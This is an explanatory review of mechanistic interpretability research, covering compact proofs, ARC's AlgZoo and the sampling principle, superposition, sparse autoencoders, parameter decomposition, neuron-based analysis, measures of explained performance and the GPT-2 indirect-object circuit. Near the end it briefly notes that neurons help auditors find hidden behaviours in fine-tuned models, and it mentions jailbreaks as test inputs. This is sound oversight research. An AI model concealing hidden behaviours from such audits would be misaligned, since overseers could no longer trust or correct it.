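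The simplest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. A proof that uses the network's structure needs less computation. It shows that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the sequence 10, 40, 25, 7, the simpler ones keep 40 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and contain at most one other value, as in 10, 40, 10, 7. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

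To run in less than cubic time, the proof has to use the explanation of the attention head. The head's attention to a number depends mostly on the number's size, so the proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the worst of them is present.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
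| Also group small numbers by size | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, without using which parts vary little | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Also approximate the attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Comparing the third and fourth shows most directly what understanding contributes, because they need about the same amount of computation. Both need the lowest possible value of a sum such as $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$. Minimising each term separately takes little computation but lets $y$ have a different value in each term, which makes the result too low. The researchers know that $g$ barely changes with $z$, so they can move its average over $z$ into the first term, where $y$ has a single value, and this doubles the guarantee.

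More accurate explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat the attention scores as depending on size alone. The closer this was to being true of a network, the higher the guarantee tended to be, even among proofs of the same length.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising approach because they favour explanations with many of the properties of a good scientific explanation. But the proofs in this case led to no qualitatively new insight into the network, and the team could not find a way to reduce the computation the proofs needed for the part that copies numbers.

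### Errors that nobody can explain away

The guaranteed accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, although the network's real accuracy is the same. A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, whereas an ablation would fix them at their averages. The damage grows when several small errors combine.

Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of size 0.1 and equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to 10. A proof can rule out the worst case only if it includes a reason for the errors to cancel.

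Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. The pattern for size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the product, so that one pattern approximates the product well. However, multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation. When the researchers instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the resulting guarantee useless.

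They call these compounding structureless errors, and they suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation that a person could understand. This would be a serious obstacle for larger networks, where errors pass through many layers. It is also a reason not to treat a loose bound as proof that an explanation is wrong. As one remedy, they suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating the errors' typical effect.

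### AlgZoo: from 10 parameters to 432

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. It defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss or accuracy that researchers deduce from the weights, without assuming that inputs they haven't tried resemble those they have. Such a "mechanistic" estimate can be crude. For a network that chooses between ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis.

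There are two ways to judge the estimate. One is to compare its squared error with the error of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, adds the surprise in the facts that the explanation relies on to any remaining surprise at the network's accuracy. Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Training picks out an unusual set of weights, and the amount of selection can also be measured in bits. The Alignment Research Center counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than that amount.

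Its main example is a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read the numbers one at a time and update a list of activations $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the next number, the $W$'s are weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A last matrix turns the final activations into a score for each position.

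The smallest network in the family that the researchers describe has two neurons and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and only has to find the smaller. In an ideal version that the researchers built by hand, the final activations are $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. If the network reads 3 and then 5, its activations are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores for the two positions are then 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

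The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are less tidy. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the coefficients are positive and their values depend on which of six regions of the input plane the input is in. The researchers showed that the answer is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, accuracy requires the coefficients to be almost equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

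The surprise totals about 40 bits: 14 from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the coefficients in four regions, and 22 from the close agreement in the other two regions. The researchers think training plausibly involved about this much selection, so they are fairly comfortable saying they fully understand the network.

The next network has 32 parameters and four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every region separately would involve too many unexplained facts, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between regions to shorten the analysis. Their analysis was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand the network, although they are less sure, and it is the largest network for which they make this claim.

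The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, which gives it far too many regions to check, so the researchers looked for features instead. One neuron holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others depend on the largest number when one particular input is left out. These features are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest input is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A network that the researchers built by hand from this idea is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one.

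But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16. The researchers explained five of those 16 but could not untangle the dense connections of most of the other eleven. They also could not account for the errors in their approximations, which grew as the neurons became more complicated. They could describe part of what the network does but could not calculate from that description how often it is right, which they set as an open challenge.

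One reader of the post closely fitted the activity of four neurons using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. Martin Keane found that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurts its accuracy. Another participant asked him to turn his account into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close, with an approach based on which neurons are active at each step. That set is quite predictable after a large input. Once it is known, so is whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, and the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix that ordinary linear algebra can analyse. He then posted a formula for the final activations,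 but was not sure that it did what was asked. His work made progress in explaining how the network works, but did not produce an estimate of accuracy that competes with sampling.

### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is a hard method to beat for estimating a network's accuracy. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is about $0.953 \times 0.047 \approx 0.045$. After 10,000 runs, the typical error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.045/10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate based on an explanation would have to be at least that accurate with the same amount of computation.

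The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that this is always possible. Suppose a network $M$ with parameters $\theta$ receives a context $c$ and a random input $x$. According to the matching sampling principle, there is an estimator $G$ for each architecture, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ no longer than roughly the parameters themselves, such that

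$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and $G$ may take only about as long as running the network on those inputs. The context is included to stop the explanation from simply containing the right average, since the estimator has to answer many different questions about the network.

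$G$ must also be mechanistic, a condition the researchers have not managed to define formally. They illustrate it with a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 results but would not extrapolate to the remaining inputs unless the explanation justified it.

The argument for the principle is that if a network's behaviour differs from what one would naively expect by too much to be chance, the difference must have a cause in the network's structure, and an explanation can point to that cause. If some of the behaviour has no structure, the estimator can spend its time checking that part directly. For instance, if only ten of a hundred input bits matter, the explanation can identify them, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations.

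So far the evidence comes mostly from untrained networks. For feed-forward networks with random weights, researchers estimate the average output by carrying means, variances and higher-order correlations from layer to layer. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports that this is more efficient than sampling. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that the explanation has to include. The same post says that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

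### Is the standard too strict?

By this standard, very few networks have a complete explanation, and the largest has 32 parameters. The modular-addition transformer has many thousands, and its explanation was good enough to reveal when the network learned to add. It would be odd to say that Nanda and colleagues had not explained how it works. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges modular addition as earlier work aimed at full understanding, but it uses a different test, which is whether the explanation accounts for the network's level of performance, including its mistakes.

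Sampling measures accuracy with little compute, but the Alignment Research Center argues that deducing it is still useful because sampling doesn't reveal the reason for the result. Knowing the reason matters most for rare failures, which samples would seldom include. Average accuracy is also a useful test of an explanation because it is hard to get right by describing only the parts of a network that are easy to explain. For the 432-parameter network, several plausible descriptions of neurons did not yield an estimate of its accuracy.

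A more serious objection is that some networks may have no short description. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes an earlier contest in which researchers had to recover the secret rule that a small transformer had learned. The organiser, Stephen Casper, marked it as solved with an asterisk, because the winners did not find the rule but made a strong case that finding it was intractable. A standard that required a compact, readable rule would count such a network as a failure of interpretability, even though the cause was the network itself.

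The matching sampling principle avoids this objection because it doesn't require the explanation to be readable. The explanation can be as long as the network's parameters and just as incomprehensible to a person, provided an algorithm can use it. In this respect the standard is more lenient than the one researchers applied to modular addition. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the Alignment Research Center says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach. If the approach succeeded, researchers could have a complete explanation of a network without anyone understanding the explanation.

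The standard also covers less than the word "complete" implies. The AlgZoo estimates are for inputs drawn from one standard random distribution, so an explanation could predict the network's accuracy on those inputs almost exactly and still not cover numbers from a different range.

The strongest argument for keeping a high standard is that some very small networks have not yet been explained well enough to meet it. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a method that fully explained such a model should also be able to explain a 432-parameter network. The known methods leave most of the neurons in a 16-neuron network unexplained, so it is hard to claim that anyone has a method for explaining a whole language model. This is not an argument against partial explanations, which some researchers prefer for practical reasons.

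## What are the parts of a large model, and how much of its performance do they explain?

The AlgZoo researchers could examine all 16 neurons of their network. A large language model has millions, so explaining it depends on finding parts that people can describe separately and that together account for most of its performance. Researchers first tried neurons, then features learned by a second network, and more recently pieces of the weights. In 2026, several went back to neurons.

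### Why researchers abandoned neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes an image-model neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As far as anyone could tell, cats and cars share no property that the neuron might be detecting. Labelling it a cat detector would be wrong whenever it responded to a car, and someone tracing a circuit through it could not tell whether it was passing on information about cats or cars.

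Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

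*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons why the field moved on. Models seemed to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons, so there was no obvious place to look for it.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction and tolerate small overlaps, as long as few features are active at once.

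Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of two neurons that represent five features. Suppose the features are arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, 72° apart, and the network reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right feature.

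If the second and fifth features are active together, their arrows add up to one of length 0.62 pointing towards the first corner. The first feature then reads 0.62 although it is absent, while the two present features read only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. Anthropic researchers also trained a small network to store 400 features with 30 neurons, which required some scheme of this kind.

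Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes neurons polysemantic because most feature directions point partly along each neuron's axis. But a polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and two perpendicular features, each at 45° to both neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and a rotation would separate them.

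### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that overlap, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from a large collection of the model's activations. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a strength $f_i$ for each feature in a dictionary, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from those strengths:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

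Here $e_i$ is the direction the encoder reads for feature $i$, $d_i$ is the direction the decoder writes, and $b$ and $c_i$ are constants. The dictionary usually has many more features than $h$ has numbers. The list of strengths is a sparse code, which means that nearly all of it should be zero for any one token. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild $h$ from thousands of features at once, and those features need not correspond to anything meaningful. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse code but takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts its output, so it imitates the layer's computation. In nuppal's *Tracing Feature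 Circuits* (2026), transcoders for the queries and keys of GPT-2's attention heads used about 10 to 20 features per token.

Researchers then label each feature by looking at texts that activate it. One way to score the result is intruder detection, in which a language model is given several texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. A high score means the activating texts have something in common. Intruder detection doesn't test whether the model being explained uses the feature in the way its label suggests.

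The pentagon also shows how the method can identify the wrong features. Activations of length 0.62 towards the first corner could come from the first feature at strength 0.62 or from the second and fifth features, each at strength 1. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but training favours the first because its penalty is 0.62λ rather than 2λ, even if the model had combined the other two features.

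Dictionary size also affects what researchers find. With a larger dictionary, an autoencoder can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. In the extreme, it could give every training example its own feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic concern, that autoencoders can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers therefore need to compare a set of sensibly labelled features with results from an untrained network before treating it as evidence about what training produced.

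Even a perfect dictionary of features would not make the model's weights easy to interpret. Features interact through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so some pairs have strong connections that serve no purpose. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found such connections in a one-layer transformer that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The strongest direct connection from the word's "IN" token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only do harm, but it persists because other parts of the model outweigh its effect.

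The researchers rewrote the transformer's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% that affected the output least raised the loss by only 0.01, but the connections that improved predictions still outnumbered the original parameters. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so reading a circuit from its largest weights, as researchers did with curve detectors, is less reliable in this setting.

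### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

An autoencoder's features don't correspond to particular parameters, which makes it hard to use them to edit a model or to predict what it will do on different data. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take the weights themselves apart. Their method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

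$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each piece measures how far the activations point along one direction, $v_c$, and writes that amount along another, $u_c$. The pieces and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the matrix, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations that share neurons.

For any one token, the model should need only a few of the pieces. Another network estimates each piece's importance $g_c$ at that token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Bushnaq and colleagues test these estimates by running the model with altered weights

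$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \quad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1.$$

Essential pieces have to stay, but the output should hardly change when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed or shrunk by any amount. This test is stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both must count as important.

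Checking every combination would take too long, so training uses random combinations and adversarial ones, which an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible. Two terms of the training loss penalise changes in the output under these two kinds of test. The other three penalise having many important pieces per token, pieces that matter on many tokens, and a large remainder.

The team applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, and the decomposition used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable role. One responded to conjunctions such as *and* and *but*, and another to words such as *there* that often come before a form of *to be*. Most of the pieces in the attention layer the team examined spread across several heads, which suggests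 that a single head is often the wrong unit for describing attention.

Feature splitting also seems to be less of a problem. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the extra features. The researchers also used their understanding of the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand and change how it predicts emoticons.

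The adversarial tests, in which an optimiser searched for harmful combinations of the supposedly unimportant pieces, gave a weaker result. KL divergence measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ, with 0 meaning they are identical. After 20 steps of optimisation, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with about 67 when the researchers removed every weight matrix. So some combinations of these pieces can still do a lot of damage. This robustness is far from complete, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

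### The return to neurons

Cammarata was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, which helped popularise the idea of superposition. In 2026 he argued that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence. He said the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of ordinary problems with its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

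Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car. They were not more incoherent, as they should have been if networks mix unrelated features when they run out of neurons. *Zoom In* had described a car feature that seemed to be stored among dog neurons for later layers to retrieve, but according to Cammarata, nothing in the network retrieves it.

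Cammarata argues that much of the remaining mixture has a common origin. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata calls this growth from one use to a related one "recursive generalization".

His best-known estimate counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of its input,

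$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second decides the sign. A positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs (or poles) can do different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

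His colleagues at Goodfire then tested neurons more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

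They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the results into modes, each corresponding to one computational role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents experimented on each neuron and then wrote a description of it. Another model could use the description to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether the neuron would fire on a passage when the alternatives were random texts. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what drives the neurons, because the texts were new.

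Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They studied one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by those inputs alone, and an earlier automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

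Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, which expresses a direction in the residual stream as words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. These results answer the three original objections for neurons' outputs, but not for what neurons respond to.

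These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, which needs compression more because it has to hold everything the layers exchange. She argues that superposition among the neurons as well would cause too much interference. She also points out that parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the feed-forward layers than those layers have neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more pieces than neurons.

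The features found in autoencoder research may be individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for transcoder features that read and write almost the same directions as a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders for open models, such features made up about half of the active features in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when a transcoder was retrained from a different random start.

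Some of the remaining features were useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that was active on the right phrase for 75.6% of them, while almost none had such a neuron. A classifier using the neurons could still detect the phrases very accurately, which is another case where information can be read from a model although no single unit is dedicated to it. For rare and specific things, a learned dictionary can offer clearer units than neurons do.

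### Thresholds, datasets and larger models

Nearly all the evidence on neurons concerns strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but clearly harder when they came from the whole range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even neurons closely associated with one concept respond to others, though each concept tends to produce activations of a different size. Cammarata acknowledges that his 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. His example is a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one reader might count as one topic and another as three.

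The pruning result is the main reply to this objection, because the meaning of weak activations matters less if they hardly affect the loss. But the 92.2% figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. Because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed still rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

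The same post points out that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged one expert that processes every token. When that expert's neurons are counted too, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together gives the same loss with only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts.

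This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, but it shows how much work remains after labelling them. A description of 286,000 neurons for every token would be no easier to use than the model itself unless it also explained how the neurons work together.

Another objection concerns the texts researchers use to test the descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is valuable for what it predicts in unfamiliar situations, and suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The 95% prediction score is weak evidence that the descriptions would predict well in such situations. For example, one neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, so a description that mentioned only Colorado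 would do well against random text but miss the tornadoes. Results from one less ordinary setting are encouraging. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### How to measure the explained share

To test how much of a model's performance a set of parts explains, researchers run the model with only those parts and measure its loss. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%.

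Many papers convert the result into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when researchers remove those activations. If the ablated loss were 10, the replaced loss 2.2 and the original loss 2.0, the reconstruction would recover $7.8/8 = 97.5\%$ of the loss increase caused by removing the activations.

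This percentage makes the explanation look more complete than it is, because the ablated model is a very low standard. Its loss of 10 is about the same as guessing at random among 22,000 tokens, and even a crude model based only on word frequencies does far better. The last small improvements in loss take most of the training but hardly affect the percentage.

Compute equivalence asks instead how much training would have produced a model as good as the reconstruction. Suppose that loss falls as the training compute $C$ to the power −0.05. Then the equivalent share of the compute is

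$$\frac{C_{\text{replaced}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{replaced}}}\right)^{20} = \left(\frac{2.0}{2.2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.15.$$

The reconstruction that recovers 97.5% of the loss is therefore only as good as a model trained with about 15% of the compute.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) used this argument to criticise the autoencoders of the time. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually made a model perform as if it had received less than a tenth or even a hundredth of its training compute. He added that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Under the invented formula, the first rise is equivalent to keeping 0.3% of the training compute, and the second to keeping 12%. In the replies, Leo Gao agreed that loss recovered gives misleadingly large numbers, and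 Neel Nanda cautioned that the right curve for converting loss into compute is usually hard to find.

### What the parts recover

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an early measurement of how much of a large model's performance its features explain. They replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the modified model performed as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

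Bushnaq and colleagues measured the same quantity for their parameter components by finding the point in training at which the original model had reached the same loss. Their results and the pruning result for neurons are below.

| Parts kept | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All parameter components, without the remainder $\Delta$ | Whole 67M-parameter model, except its token-conversion matrices | Loss 2.72 instead of 2.71; 82% of the compute |
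| Important components, plus random amounts of the others | The same | Loss 2.84; 27% of the compute |
| Only components with some importance | The same | Loss 2.94; 12% of the compute |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | The same | Loss 3.02; 8% of the compute |
| Strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Loss 2.9% higher |

The 82% figure is mainly a check that the pieces add up to nearly the original weights. The 12% figure is a better measure of how well the pieces explain the model, because it comes from running the model with only the roughly 205 pieces per position that the method selects as relevant. This result is slightly better than the GPT-4 one, and the decomposition covers nearly a whole model instead of one layer, but the model is tiny. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about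 equally well.

The neuron result is harder to place on this scale. Under the invented formula, a 2.9% higher loss would equal about 56% of the compute. But the same formula would give 20% for the parameter components that actually reached 12%, so the true figure for the neurons could be much lower. The test also left attention and the always-active expert intact, and the remaining neurons kept their exact activations, whereas an autoencoder has to approximate everything it replaces.

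Shabalin and Piotrowski made a more direct comparison on Gemma 3 4B. When they removed the weaker neurons, the rest did worse than transcoders at reconstructing the layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. After they trained an additional matrix to correct the output, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did but still reconstructed the output worse. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. However, the neurons' score depends partly on the correction matrix, which no one has interpreted.

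The training objective can also determine which method performs better. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their small model, parameter components gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods towards matching objectives, although the parameter components still performed better on measures they had not trained for.

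### Replacing activations with their descriptions

All of these measurements can give a high score to parts that nobody understands. An autoencoder could reconstruct a layer perfectly with features that have no sensible labels, and pruning keeps a neuron's activations whether or not anyone knows what they mean. A stricter test uses only a neuron's written description. A language model reads the description and a passage of text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers then replace the real activations with these simulated ones, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure the loss.

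A description that leaves out part of what the neuron does will produce wrong activations, and the loss will rise if the missing part matters. A correct but vague description will also produce wrong activations, because *responds to places* doesn't specify how strongly the neuron should respond to *Denver*. Unlike a simple comparison of real and simulated activations, the test isn't affected by errors that don't change the model's predictions.

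Tigges and colleagues found that simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. If removing a neuron raised the loss on some passages by 0.05, and at most 0.04 of that was repairable, a typical description would undo about 0.03. This is much better than the 2023 results suggested, and it tests understanding more directly than any of the compute figures.

The 73% score also applies only to strong activations and to the removal of individual neurons. Even after pruning, the same model keeps 320 neurons per layer on each token. If all of their activations were supplied from descriptions at once, errors in early layers would change the inputs to later ones, and these errors might not cancel. We therefore can't tell from a score of 73% for one neuron whether the model would still make useful predictions.

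## How are parts combined into an explanation of one behaviour?

Labelled neurons or features explain a behaviour only once researchers know which of them take part and how they affect each other. Researchers usually choose one narrow behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. The best-known early circuit in a language model consists of whole attention heads, while later ones consist of features, neurons or single weights.

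### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, it continues with *Mary*, the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose this task for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

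The measure of performance was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, this method sends a new value along only chosen connections, so researchers can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads. The new values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

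This led first to a few late heads that directly raise the correct name's score, then to the heads that control what those attend to, and so on. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

1. At the second *John*, duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John* and pass on its position. Induction heads provide the same information by another route, with help from heads that attend to the previous token.
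2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence. There they change the queries of the name-mover heads so that those attend less to *John*.
3. The name-mover heads attend to *Mary* and copy it to the output.

Two more groups complete the circuit. Negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers do little unless the ordinary name movers are missing. In total the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

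When Wang and colleagues fixed all the other heads at their averages, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value. But they left the feed-forward layers intact and did not explain them. Removing any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second *John*.

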